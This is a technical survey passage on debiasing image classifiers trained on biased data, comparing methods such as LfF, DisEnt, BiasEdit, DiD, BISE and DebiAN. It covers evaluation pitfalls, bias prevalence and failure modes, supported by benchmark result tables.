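1. Set aside images that played no part in training and label their bias attribute. Choose equal numbers for every combination of class and bias, and use separate images to train and test the probes. With 1,000 test images and a two-valued bias, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so this set can't detect very small leaks. *This step needs bias labels.*
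2. Take other held-out images with the same bias as the training set, shuffle their bias vectors, and compare C_i's accuracy before and after. A large drop means that C_i depends on z_b. *Class labels are enough*, because nearly all of these images are aligned. Skip this step if C_i receives only z_i.
3. Train probes to predict the bias from z_i, using a linear probe and at least two nonlinear kinds, on all classes together and within each class. Repeat them with random labels and with an untrained encoder. *This step needs the bias labels from step 1.*
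4. Use the same kinds of probe to predict the class from z_b, and check that z_b does reveal the bias. *The balanced images from step 1 are necessary here too.*
5. Decode some exchanged vectors and ask a person who doesn't know which part came from where to describe the changes. *No bias labels are necessary*, but the person has to be able to recognise the bias.
6. If the method uses pseudo-labels, calculate their recall and correctness by group, then retrain with random labels. *Both need bias labels for evaluation.* Retraining with true labels needs them for the whole training set, so it is mainly practical on benchmarks.

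Without bias labels, only steps 2 and 5 are possible, and neither can rule out bias information in z_i. Even with labels, the probes test only for the labeled attribute.

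## Do these methods beat ordinary training in fair tests?

Papers that propose a debiasing method nearly always report that it beats ordinary training. The size of the improvement depends partly on how the researchers chose the method's settings and when they stopped training, and biased data make both choices unusually hard.

### How researchers choose settings

A validation set held out from biased training data is biased too, so a model that uses only colour may score higher on it than one that has stopped using colour. A validation set that resembled the unbiased test set would avoid this problem, but building one would require bias labels.

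Many papers don't explain how they dealt with this. Lee, the first author of DisEnt, and colleagues compared nine training methods and found no stated procedure in the ReBias, LfF or DisEnt papers. The EnD paper does describe its procedure, which used a validation set with equal numbers of aligned and conflicting examples and therefore required bias labels. According to *BiasEdit*, the DisEnt and BiasEnsemble papers chose their final models by accuracy on the conflicting test images.

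*BiasEdit* also shows how much this choice matters. For each method, it compares the model version that did best on biased validation data with the one that did best on the conflicting test images. The table gives accuracy on conflicting images at a conflict ratio of 1%.

| Dataset | Method | Chosen on biased validation data | Chosen on conflicting test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | ordinary training | 37.8% | 40.6% |
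| Colored MNIST | LfF | 50.4% | 71.0% |
| Colored MNIST | DisEnt | 25.2% | 72.5% |
| BFFHQ | ordinary training | 54.5% | 58.8% |
| BFFHQ | LfF | 54.6% | 65.7% |
| BFFHQ | DisEnt | 51.5% | 63.5% |

On digits, using the test images to choose which saved version of a model to score adds 47 points to DisEnt's result but less than 3 to that of ordinary training. This moves DisEnt from 13 points behind ordinary training to 32 points ahead. The debiasing methods gain more because their accuracy on conflicting images varies more from one saved version to another.

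DisEnt did better when conflicting examples were more common. At a conflict ratio of 5%, with the model chosen on biased validation data, it scored 85.7% on conflicting digits, compared with 76.8% for ordinary training. On conflicting faces, it still scored lower than ordinary training, at 73.4% compared with 76.9%.

### The Align-Conflict score

Lee and colleagues propose a compromise called the Align-Conflict (AC) score. It leaves the validation set as it is but measures accuracy separately on its aligned and conflicting examples. If these accuracies are A and C, the score is their harmonic mean:

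AC = 2AC / (A + C),

where the right-hand side multiplies the two accuracies. The harmonic mean stays low if either accuracy is low. Suppose one model gets 99% of aligned and 40% of conflicting examples right, and another gets 90% and 80%. At a conflict ratio of 1%, average accuracy favours the first model, by 98.4% to 89.9%. The AC score favours the second, by 84.7% to 57.0%.

To test the AC score, the researchers chose settings and stopping points for all nine methods twice, first by average accuracy and then by AC score. At a conflict ratio of 1%, selecting by AC score raised the methods' mean accuracy on conflicting test images from 39.5% to 51.1% on Colored MNIST and from 36.1% to 54.8% on Waterbirds. On BFFHQ it rose by only 1.5 points.

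The AC score still requires someone to mark every validation example as aligned or conflicting, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Marking these examples takes much less work than labelling the training set, but a method tuned with the score avoids bias labels only during training.

The score can also be noisy, because a small biased validation set contains very few conflicting examples. In the experiment with smaller biased networks on BFFHQ, the reported accuracies on conflicting validation faces are consistent with a set of only 20 such faces. At that size, the standard error is about 11 points, so a worse setting could easily score higher by chance.

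*Debiasify*, by Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues, and *ShortcutProbe* both criticise label-free methods in general for this dependence. Because of it, Kirichenko and colleagues had already argued in 2022 that anyone who has such labels should use them to train a better model and not just to choose settings.

### Nine methods under the same conditions

Lee and colleagues then compared the nine methods, including ordinary training, using the AC score throughout. All methods used the same network architecture on a given dataset, and each score is the mean of five runs. They also added a conflict ratio of 20%, since earlier papers had stopped at 5%. The table gives unbiased accuracy for three of the nine methods.

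| Dataset | Method | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | ordinary training | 34.6% | 49.9% | 66.8% | 81.6% | 92.8% |
| Colored MNIST | LfF | 62.0% | 76.2% | 82.6% | 86.4% | 90.8% |
| Colored MNIST | DisEnt | 60.0% | 73.3% | 76.9% | 84.1% | 92.0% |
| BFFHQ | ordinary training | 73.5% | 78.1% | 81.5% | 89.4% | 95.5% |
| BFFHQ | LfF | 73.1% | 73.4% | 77.2% | 78.6% | 83.6% |
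| BFFHQ | DisEnt | 71.7% | 76.1% | 79.2% | 85.1% | 91.0% |
| Waterbirds | ordinary training | 64.2% | 64.3% | 68.9% | 73.2% | 79.2% |
| Waterbirds | LfF | 59.8% | 61.7% | 66.1% | 65.8% | 72.9% |
| Waterbirds | DisEnt | 66.6% | 66.2% | 53.9% | 74.4% | 77.2% |
| BAR | ordinary training | – | 81.4% | – | 90.9% | 95.1% |
| BAR | LfF | – | 82.1% | – | 90.7% | 95.6% |
| BAR | DisEnt | – | 82.8% | – | 91.3% | 95.6% |

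On digits, DisEnt still beats ordinary training by a wide margin when the bias is severe, but it no longer beats LfF. At a conflict ratio of 0.5%, it led LfF by almost 13 points in the DisEnt paper and trails by 2 here. Most of the change comes from LfF, which scores nearly 10 points higher than it did in that paper. This supports the suspicion that the original comparison used a weak version of LfF.

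On BFFHQ, DisEnt has lower unbiased accuracy than ordinary training at every conflict ratio. On conflicting faces alone, which the method is meant to help with, it leads only at the 1% and 2% ratios, by less than 2 points. At 20%, it scores 89.3% on these faces, while ordinary training scores 92.9%. Giving extra weight to conflicting faces evidently did not help the network recognise them once it had a fair number to learn from.

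On BAR, DisEnt has the highest accuracy of the nine methods at a conflict ratio of 1% and ties for the highest at 20%, but it beats ordinary training by only 0.4 to 1.5 points. The first version of the DisEnt paper reported a lead of 17 points on BAR, with much lower scores for both methods. The re-test used a pretrained network for this dataset, which probably left much less for debiasing to improve.

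The results on Waterbirds are erratic. DisEnt beats ordinary training by about 2 points at the two lowest ratios of conflicting examples, but trails it by 15 points at 2%, where it classifies only 37.9% of the conflicting birds correctly. Its accuracy falls as conflicting examples become more common, which suggests unstable training or an unlucky choice of settings.

Architecture can matter as much as the method. ReBias reached 87.4% accuracy on digits at a 1% conflict ratio in the DisEnt paper but only 31.0% in the re-test. ReBias limits a second model to small patches of the image, but the re-test used a fully connected network for digits, which doesn't process images in patches. On BFFHQ, with a convolutional network, ReBias had the highest accuracy at every ratio.

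### Bias magnitude and bias prevalence

In the standard benchmarks, every value of the bias attribute is associated with a class. For example, each colour is paired with a digit, or each background with a type of bird. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Debiasing* that biases in real data rarely cover every value. They propose two measures of bias, one for a single value of the attribute and one for the whole dataset.

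Bias magnitude measures how much a value a of the bias attribute, such as the colour red, changes the probabilities of the classes:

magnitude(a) = Σ_y P(y) log [P(y) / P(y | b = a)].

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities overall and those among examples with that value. It is zero if red images contain the ten digits in the same proportions as the whole dataset. If the digits are equally common overall, the divergence is 0.37 when half of all red images show the same digit and the rest are evenly divided, and 3.20 when 98% do.

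Bias prevalence is the share of examples that have a strongly biased value:

prevalence = Σ P(b = a), summed over every value a with a magnitude above a threshold θ.

In Colored MNIST, prevalence is 1 because every colour predicts a digit. An example is bias-neutral, neither aligned nor conflicting, if its value of the bias attribute does not predict any class.

With a threshold of 0.1, Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of 0.08 for gender and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. In COCO, a skateboard is a strong sign that the person is a man, but few photographs contain one. They found a prevalence of 0.15 for race and predicted risk in COMPAS, a set of records on people convicted of crimes.

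They also show that high prevalence requires special conditions. Suppose half of the photographs show men and 8% contain a skateboard. Even if every skateboarder is a man, 46% of the photographs without a skateboard still show men, so the absence of a skateboard barely helps predict gender. Both values of a binary bias attribute can be strongly predictive only if the attribute is about as common as the class it accompanies. Even then, the more common value loses its predictive power if the class is rare.

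This evidence is mixed and comes from only a handful of datasets. CelebA has the same pattern as the benchmarks when the class is heavy make-up and the bias attribute is gender. So severe, complete biases do occur in real photographs, but a method that works only on them has limited use.

### Why bias-neutral examples get too little weight

Relative difficulty weights are based on the assumption that an example with a low loss under the biased model is bias-aligned. This is reasonable when bias-aligned examples are highly prevalent, because the biased model can then use colour to classify nearly every image.

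Now suppose that red predicts the digit six and the other nine colours are unrelated to the class. The biased model can't use colour to classify a blue four, so it learns the shape. Most of its training images are like this, so it becomes good at them. If it gives the blue four a probability of 0.95 and the main model gives it 0.70, the losses are 0.05 and 0.36, and the image's weight is about 0.13. The main model then learns little from the blue four, although such images are the best evidence about shape in the dataset.

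Kuang and colleagues tracked the weights during training and found that LfF gave bias-neutral examples very little weight. They then tested several methods on four kinds of training data. In the first, each colour accompanies its digit half the time. In the second, one colour accompanies its digit 98% of the time and the rest are unrelated to the class. The third is the usual benchmark, where all ten colours accompany their digits 98% of the time. The fourth has no bias. The table gives accuracy on balanced test images. Corrupted CIFAR-10 uses image corruptions instead of colours.

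| Dataset | Bias in the training data | Ordinary training | LfF | DisEnt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | all colours, 50% | 91.7% | 69.7% | 74.9% |
| Colored MNIST | one colour, 98% | 89.8% | 63.3% | 72.2% |
| Colored MNIST | all colours, 98% | 53.4% | 64.6% | 67.4% |
| Colored MNIST | none | 94.1% | 70.2% | 75.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | all corruptions, 50% | 64.3% | 55.4% | 56.1% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | one corruption, 98% | 65.1% | 54.1% | 54.5% |
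| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | all corruptions, 98% | 35.4% | 39.0% | 39.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | none | 67.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |

Both debiasing methods beat ordinary training only on the usual benchmark. With no bias, DisEnt loses 19 points on digits and 9 on objects. Someone who only suspects a bias would therefore take a considerable risk by using DisEnt.

BiasEnsemble reduced the damage on digits but did not remove it. Combined with DisEnt, it reached 80.7% on unbiased digits. On unbiased objects, the combination scored 58.6%, the same as DisEnt alone.

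The settings may explain part of these losses. Kuang and colleagues used the original papers' default settings, which were chosen for severe bias. In the nine-method re-test, where the AC score determined the settings, DisEnt was less than a point behind ordinary training on digits with a 20% conflict ratio. The two studies used different versions of the digits, so their results are not directly comparable, but careful tuning could probably recover much of the lost accuracy. However, a user without bias labels has no good way to tune the settings and may end up with the defaults.

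### Destroying the class feature

Kuang and colleagues propose a fix, Debias in Destruction (DiD), which removes the intrinsic attribute from the images used to train the biased model. For most image datasets, they cut each image into square patches and shuffle them. A shuffled four loses its recognisable shape but keeps its colour. The biased model can still learn from colour where colour is predictive, but it can learn little from a blue four, so the blue four keeps a high loss and a high weight. The main model still trains on the original images.

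The next table gives accuracy with the repair, along with ordinary training.

| Dataset | Bias in the training data | Ordinary training | LfF with DiD | DisEnt with DiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | all colours, 50% | 91.7% | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| Colored MNIST | one colour, 98% | 89.8% | 89.1% | 89.0% |
| Colored MNIST | all colours, 98% | 53.4% | 68.0% | 70.5% |
| Colored MNIST | none | 94.1% | 93.2% | 92.2% |
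| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | all corruptions, 50% | 64.3% | 62.8% | 62.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | one corruption, 98% | 65.1% | 63.1% | 61.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | all corruptions, 98% | 35.4% | 41.6% | 42.8% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | none | 67.9% | 57.3% | 64.6% |

The repair adds 17 points to DisEnt's score on unbiased digits and 6 on unbiased objects. This makes the method much safer to use, but the repaired versions still trail ordinary training everywhere except on the usual benchmark. They do have one benefit that doesn't show in average accuracy. With a single biased colour, the repaired DisEnt got 88.5% of the conflicting digits right, compared with 85.3% for ordinary training. There was no such benefit on objects, where the repaired DisEnt scored 55.3% and ordinary training 55.9%.

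DiD requires no bias labels, but it requires knowing what defines the class. For CelebA, where the class is hair colour, shuffling patches would leave the hair colour intact, so the researchers turned the images grey instead. For text, they shuffled the words, assuming that the meaning depends on word order and the bias on individual words. If class and bias both depended on shape, neither shuffling patches nor turning images grey would separate them.

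The size of the patches also matters. With a single biased corruption, LfF scored 63.1% on objects with patches 8 pixels wide, compared with 54.2% without the repair. With patches of 2, 4 or 16 pixels, it scored between 53.7% and 55.4%, about the same as without the repair. Choosing the right size again requires a validation set that reveals the bias.

The researchers also added DiD to JTT, the method that retrains on extra copies of the first network's mistakes. On CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the bias is the mention of demographic groups, worst-group accuracy rose from 59.5% to 65.9%, compared with 50.9% for ordinary training. On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences are related and the bias is the presence of negation words, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.0% to 75.7%, still slightly below the 76.4% of ordinary training.

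### Comparisons from 2026

*BiasEdit* compares DisEnt with a method that changes the images themselves. A vision-language model lists keywords for every training image, and a statistical test picks the keyword most informative about each class, such as "woman" for young faces. An image editor then changes either that attribute or the class, for example by turning a young woman into a young man or an old woman. The researchers train an ordinary classifier on the original and edited images together.

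The main test used training sets with no conflicting examples and chose each model using biased validation data, so it needed no bias labels. The table gives the average of the accuracies on aligned and conflicting examples.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | DisEnt | BiasEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 50.3% | 50.4% | 94.0% |
| BFFHQ | 68.6% | 66.5% | 80.7% |
| Dogs & Cats | 58.7% | 57.3% | 78.0% |
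| Waterbirds | 58.4% | 64.2% | 74.9% |

DisEnt had no conflicting examples to emphasise here, so it unsurprisingly scored close to ordinary training. BiasEdit gets the missing information from its pretrained models, whose training data included men and women of all ages. It therefore works only for biases that these models can identify and edit.

The same paper tests a version of CelebA with two biases. The classifier predicts whether a face is smiling, and most of the smiling faces are young or female. DisEnt raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 53.8%, but accuracy on data with the training set's bias fell from 96.6% to 79.6%. BiasEdit reached 63.4% on the worst group and kept accuracy on the biased data at 96.5%.

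Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) ran a broader benchmark, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, which compared about a dozen debiasing methods with carefully tuned ordinary training on seven image datasets. They trained many ordinary models with different settings and chose as the baseline the one whose accuracies on two demographic groups came closest to the best accuracy any model had reached on each group. They counted a debiasing method as harmless only if it did not lower accuracy for either group compared with this baseline.

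Most of the methods designed for fairness did not clearly beat the tuned ordinary model. The choice of optimiser, its learning rate and the pretrained weights affected the gap between groups more than network depth or batch size. Combining random image transformations during training consistently improved fairness without reducing accuracy.

The benchmark includes no two-branch method, and most of its methods use group labels during training. It also measures uneven performance across groups, which can have causes other than a shortcut. Its results therefore provide little direct evidence about DisEnt, but they show that an untuned ordinary model is too weak a baseline. The strong baseline also requires group labels, because the selection rule of Tan and colleagues uses them.

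### Does ordinary training already learn the intrinsic features?

Two-branch methods train a separate encoder because they assume an ordinary one would neglect the intrinsic features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this assumption on Waterbirds. They trained ordinary networks on training sets with different degrees of bias, then tested them on the usual images and on the same kind of birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

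| Birds on their usual background in training | Normal test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no bias) | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any images of birds on unusual backgrounds recognised birds almost perfectly when the background was removed. It had learned the features of the bird, but its final layer gave the background too much weight.

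These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, so they may have already learned features of birds. The researchers therefore trained other networks from scratch on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder object, which defined the class, in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the class perfectly, the networks used only the digit and got 0% accuracy on the worst group. A linear classifier could still identify the object from their features with high accuracy if the object was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck. When the digit predicted the class 99% of the time, the classifier could identify all three kinds of object well.

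This qualifies the finding from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that a network can completely ignore the harder half of an image. Such a network may still represent that half in its features without using it in its predictions.

Deep Feature Reweighting builds on this result by retraining the last layer. It fits a new linear layer to a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group, using a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. It repeats this ten times with different balanced samples and averages the weights.

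Last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. Average accuracy fell by a few points, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds. Group DRO, which uses bias labels for the whole training set, did slightly worse than last-layer retraining on Waterbirds and CivilComments but better on MultiNLI.

The method needs bias labels only for the small dataset, which came from the validation data in these experiments. Many supposedly label-free methods use the same kind of labels to choose their settings. If those labels are available anyway, training a second encoder is worthwhile only if it works better than training a new linear layer.

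After last-layer retraining, a classifier can still use the bias because the frozen features still contain it. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Unbiased subnetworks

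*Bias In, Bias Out?* looks for the intrinsic features throughout an ordinary network instead of only in its last layer. Its method, BISE, removes whole neurons or filters and leaves all the other weights in the encoder unchanged. Each neuron i with output h_i gets a trainable number m_i, and its new output is

h_i if m_i ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

Training adjusts only these numbers and a small auxiliary classifier that predicts the bias attribute from the remaining features. The loss has a cross-entropy term for the class and a penalty on how well the auxiliary classifier can predict that attribute. The cross-entropy term gives all groups equal total weight. With ten classes and a conflict ratio of 1%, each aligned example gets a weight of 0.10 and each conflicting one a weight of 90.

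On digits with coloured backgrounds, BISE raised unbiased accuracy from 88.9% to 96.1% at a conflict ratio of 1%, and from 66.1% to 90.8% at 0.3%. Removing the neurons with the smallest weights, a standard way to shrink a network, never improved on the original. At 1%, BISE without the reweighting or the penalty reached 91.9%. Reweighting alone raised this to 96.0%, and adding the penalty raised it to 96.1%. The penalty, the part meant to remove information about the bias, therefore hardly affected accuracy, but it made the networks slightly smaller.

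The paper also compares BISE with DisEnt on Corrupted CIFAR-10. The table gives unbiased accuracy at four conflict ratios. "Fine-tuned" means the researchers then trained the remaining weights with the same reweighted loss.

| Method | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 22.0% | 26.9% | 33.4% | 47.2% |
| DisEnt | 30.0% | 36.5% | 41.8% | 51.1% |
| BISE | 21.9% | 23.1% | 42.8% | 55.4% |
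| BISE, fine-tuned | 34.2% | 42.4% | 50.5% | 57.2% |

At the two lowest ratios, BISE without fine-tuning did no better than ordinary training. At 1%, its standard deviation across three runs was 11 points. Either these networks contained no unbiased subnetwork or the method failed to find one. The comparison with DisEnt is uneven because BISE started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, while DisEnt's original experiments started from random weights.

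BISE also had bias labels for the entire training set, which DisEnt did not. On the digits with coloured backgrounds, the researchers also used an unbiased validation set to choose which neurons to remove. Without this step, accuracy at a 0.3% conflict ratio was 88.3% instead of 90.8%. They did not use such a set for the Corrupted CIFAR-10 scores.

A version of BISE with pseudo-labels comes closer to DisEnt's conditions. On CelebA, it raised unbiased accuracy from 76.5% to 87.5%, compared with 89.7% for true labels. With the last subnetwork instead of the one that scored best on validation data, the pseudo-label version reached 85.1%. The pseudo-label scores are averages over the three best runs, so a typical run may do worse.

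## When does the split go wrong?

LfF and DisEnt treat the biased model's mistakes as signs of a conflict between class and bias. This inference fails when bias prevalence is low. A mistake can also mean that an image is hard to recognise or mislabelled, and a lack of mistakes can mean that the biased model has learned the class.

### The branches exchange roles

If the attribute that defines the class is easier to learn than the bias, the bias branch learns that attribute instead.

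Suppose colour is the class and digit shape is the bias attribute. Most red images show a zero, so a red seven is bias-conflicting. The biased model classifies by colour and gives the correct class a probability of 0.98 for both a red zero and a red seven. If the main model gives 0.70 for both, each gets a relative difficulty weight of 0.05. The red seven therefore gets no priority over the red zero, whereas the bias-conflicting green zero in the earlier example had a weight of 0.81.

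The high weights go to images whose colour is hard to recognise. If a faded red zero gets a probability of 0.30 from the biased model and 0.50 from the main model, its weight is 0.63. At a conflict ratio of 1%, about 99% of the faded images show the usual digit for their colour, so the main model can reduce its loss on them by using the colour. This makes it worse at the red seven. Once its probability for that image falls to 0.02, the weight is 0.020 / (0.020 + 3.91), or about 0.005, so the image that could correct the error has almost no influence.

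Feature swapping can make the exchange worse. The class information is now in z_b, which swapping replaces with the z_b of a random image. The intrinsic classifier C_i then has to rely on z_i, and a z_i that encodes digit shape still predicts the class for 99% of the training images.

The best evidence concerns the first half of this process, in which the biased model learns the class. In *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations*, Barbano, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022) trained an ordinary network on digits with coloured backgrounds, clustered its feature vectors, and used the clusters as bias pseudo-labels. They then trained a second network with EnD, which pushes apart the features of images with the same bias label and pulls together those of images with the same class but different bias labels. The table gives unbiased accuracy.

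| Conflict ratio | Ordinary training | Pseudo-labels after 80 epochs | Pseudo-labels after 10 epochs | True bias labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4% | 53.9% | 55.3% | 52.3% |
| 0.3% | 33.4% | 82.2% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
| 0.5% | 72.1% | 74.4% | 92.9% | 93.9% |
| 1% | 89.1% | 88.1% | 93.5% | 96.0% |

At the two lowest ratios, late pseudo-labels worked about as well as true ones, but at 1% they gave slightly lower accuracy than no debiasing. By the time those 1% labels were made, the first network was classifying most digits by shape, so its clusters probably followed the digit as well as the colour. EnD would then push apart images of the same digit, which makes classification harder. Clustering after 10 epochs avoided most of the problem.

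Barbano and colleagues also simulated a complete exchange by using the class labels as bias labels. At a conflict ratio of 0.5%, accuracy was 72.3%, about the same as with ordinary training, because tuning had reduced the weight of the harmful term to almost zero. The tuning used a validation set with randomly coloured backgrounds.

*Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes* (Seo, Lee and Han, 2021) tested LfF on Waterbirds. LfF raised worst-group accuracy from 62.4% to 68.0% when the class was the bird, but lowered it from 73.3% to 62.4% when the class was the background. An easy class does not always cause harm. When colour was the class on coloured digits, LfF scored 99.91% and ordinary training scored 99.95%.

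On six CelebA attributes for which ordinary training showed little gender bias, LfF lowered mean unbiased accuracy from 87.9% to 63.6%. Accuracy for the class "attractive" fell to 30.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Seo and colleagues attribute these results to LfF's code, which they say fixes the feature extractor and trains only the final classification layer. When they applied LfF to the last layer of a fully trained ordinary network, mean accuracy stayed at 87.9%. The results therefore show that LfF can be harmful when there is little bias. They don't show that its two models exchanged roles, although a main model could score as low as 30.2% if it learned mostly from faces that resemble the other class.

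The paper's own method, BPA, divides each class into clusters and weights each cluster by its average loss divided by its size. It reached 88.9% on the same six attributes, so it did not hurt performance where there was little bias to correct.

### Several biases at once

A face can reveal gender through make-up, hairstyle and other cues, and a biased model may detect only some of them. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (Li, Hoogs and Xu, 2022) introduced Multi-Color MNIST to study this problem. Each digit's background has one colour on the left and another on the right. In the main experiment, the left side has the digit's usual left colour in 99% of training images, and the right side has its usual right colour in 95%. The table gives test accuracy for each combination of usual and unusual left and right colours, averaged over three runs.

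| Left colour | Right colour | Ordinary training | LfF | DebiAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aligned | aligned | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| aligned | conflicting | 97.1% | 4.7% | 95.6% |
| conflicting | aligned | 27.5% | 98.6% | 76.5% |
| conflicting | conflicting | 5.2% | 5.1% | 16.0% |
| mean of the four | | 57.4% | 52.0% | 72.0% |

LfF removed the model's dependence on the left colour but made it depend on the right colour instead, because of how LfF weights examples. If the two colours vary independently, 100 of every 10,000 images have an unusual left colour. LfF gives these images high weights, but 95 of them have the usual right colour and only 5 conflict with both biases, so the right colour remains an excellent shortcut. Another 495 images have only an unusual right colour, but they get low weights because the biased model classifies them correctly by their left colour.

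When both colours were the usual ones in 95% of images, LfF's result depended on the random starting values. In two runs, its biased model first learned the colour on the right and gradually learned both. In the third, it mainly learned the colour on the left. The main model's accuracy on images where only the colour on the right was unusual averaged 71.1%, with a standard deviation of 33.7 points, so a single run could look like a success or a failure.

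DebiAN, the method from the same paper, searches for biases in the main model's predictions instead of in the dataset. It has two networks, a discoverer and a classifier. The discoverer takes images of one class and divides them into two groups so that the classifier does much better on one group than on the other. If P₁ and P₀ are the classifier's average probabilities for the correct class in the two groups, the discoverer minimises

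L_D = −log |P₁ − P₀| − log (1 − |s₁ − s₀|),

where s₁ and s₀ are the shares of images in each group. With averages of 0.95 and 0.35, the first term is 0.51. The second term prevents the discoverer from putting every image in one group.

The classifier then trains with the loss

L_C = (1 + w) · CE,

where w is the probability that an image belongs to the group on which the classifier does worse. The two networks take turns, with one frozen while the other trains. When the classifier stops relying on the left colour, the gap between those groups closes, and the discoverer has to look for another one. LfF's biased model never uses the main model's predictions, so it keeps identifying the same bias throughout training.

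DebiAN was much more stable when the two biases were equally strong, with a mean accuracy of 81.8% compared with 68.5% for LfF and 76.0% for ordinary training. In the main experiment, however, it classified only 16.0% of the digits correctly when both colours were unusual, and 11.5% without the alternation.

The penalty for unequal groups also causes problems when bias is severe, because a correct 99-to-1 split would incur a penalty of −log 0.02, or 3.9. Li and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, but removing the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy for blond hair on CelebA from 52.9% to 38.5%. DebiAN is also not always the better choice for a single bias. On ordinary coloured digits at a 1% conflict ratio, it scored 43.3% on conflicting images and 99.9% on aligned ones, while LfF scored 67.2% and 62.0%.

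*Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi, 2025) proposes GMBM, a method for mitigating several known biases. GMBM trains one encoder for each bias and adds the resulting bias features to the image features while the classifier learns the class. It then discards the added features and fine-tunes the main network, penalising changes in the loss along the bias directions. The researchers report improvements of up to 8% in worst-group accuracy. GMBM needs labels for every bias during training, though not at prediction time, so it cannot replace DebiAN when the biases are unknown.

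Pretrained models can also supply the missing knowledge. *VB-Mitigator* (2025), a framework for comparing debiasing methods, lists MAVias as needing no bias labels because it infers the visual biases with foundation models. Like BiasEdit, MAVias can only correct biases that its pretrained models detect.

### When class and bias share the same evidence

Signs of age and gender overlap in a face. Smooth-looking skin can indicate youth, but it can also come from make-up, which is a sign of gender in many datasets.

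A simple model shows why this is a problem. Let age be a = +1 for young and −1 for old, and gender be g = +1 for women and −1 for men. Suppose that the smoothness of the skin is

s = a + g.

Young women then score 2, old men −2, and both young men and old women 0. Smoothness predicts age almost perfectly on BFFHQ, where nearly all the training faces are young women or old men, but by itself it doesn't help predict age among the conflicting faces.

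Smoothness is still useful if the classifier is also given gender, because a = s − g. But among people of the same age, smoothness reveals gender. An intrinsic vector that adds no information about gender beyond what age provides must therefore exclude smoothness, so removing the bias also removes evidence about the class.

Feature swapping penalises the correct use of this evidence. Suppose z_i contains smoothness and z_b contains gender, with −1 for men and 1 for women. For a young man with smoothness 0, C_i can subtract gender from smoothness to get 0 − (−1) = 1 and correctly predict "young". After a swap with a woman's bias vector, the same calculation gives 0 − 1 = −1, or "old", although the label is still "young". Training therefore pushes C_i away from correcting for gender. The classifier can still predict age correctly if other cues, such as grey hair, indicate age independently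 of gender.

Debiasing with true bias labels gives some idea of how much shared evidence matters. In the CelebA results that Barbano and colleagues report, EnD with true gender labels raised accuracy on conflicting faces from 52.5% to 87.5% when the class was hair colour. When the class was heavy make-up, accuracy rose from 33.8% to only 53.7%, close to chance. Group DRO, which also uses the true labels, reached 83.4% for hair colour and 50.2% for make-up. Shared evidence could plausibly explain the gap, but CelebA also contains few men with heavy make-up, which may be part of the reason.

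Age and gender can at least be partly separated. The same paper reports results for networks trained only on women under 30 and men of 40 or over. On faces with the opposite combinations, gender accuracy was 59.9% with ordinary training and 81.3% with the clustering method. Age accuracy rose from 54.3% to 80.4%. However, the researchers tuned their method on some of these opposite faces, which a user with only the biased dataset would not have.

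GMBM penalises only the part of each bias vector that is perpendicular to the image's main feature vector. This protects information that both vectors contain, but leaves any bias in the shared part untouched.

### Training sets without conflicting examples

At a conflict ratio of zero, both the biased model and the main model can classify every training image correctly by colour. Once the two have equal losses, every image has a relative difficulty weight of 0.5, and LfF becomes ordinary training with a constant factor in the loss.

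Swapping still creates combinations that are absent from the data, such as the intrinsic vector of a red zero with the colour vector of a green seven, but this only trains C_i to ignore the colour in z_b. With no real conflicting images, nothing trains the intrinsic encoder to leave colour out of z_i. If both vectors encode only colour, both classifiers still have almost zero loss before and after the swap.

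Duboudin, Dellandréa and colleagues (2023), in *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation*, tested this case with three shortcuts that had no exceptions in the training data: the colour of a digit, and the colour or the position of a small patch added to CIFAR-10 photographs. In the test images, the shortcut was the same for every class, so it gave no information. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

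| Shortcut | Ordinary training | LfF | DisEnt | New method | Ordinary training on the original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour of the digit | 18.8% | 9.8% | 14.8% | 97.3% | 99.4% |
| colour of the patch | 10.3% | 10.2% | 10.0% | 78.9% | 77.4% |
| position of the patch | 10.0% | 10.6% | 10.2% | 75.6% | 77.4% |

LfF and DisEnt did no better than ordinary training. The new method first trains a classifier that learns the shortcut. An encoder and decoder then rebuild each image to leave a second classifier as unsure as possible about the class, while keeping whatever the first classifier did not use. The second classifier trains on the original and rebuilt images, so it has to learn the remaining evidence.

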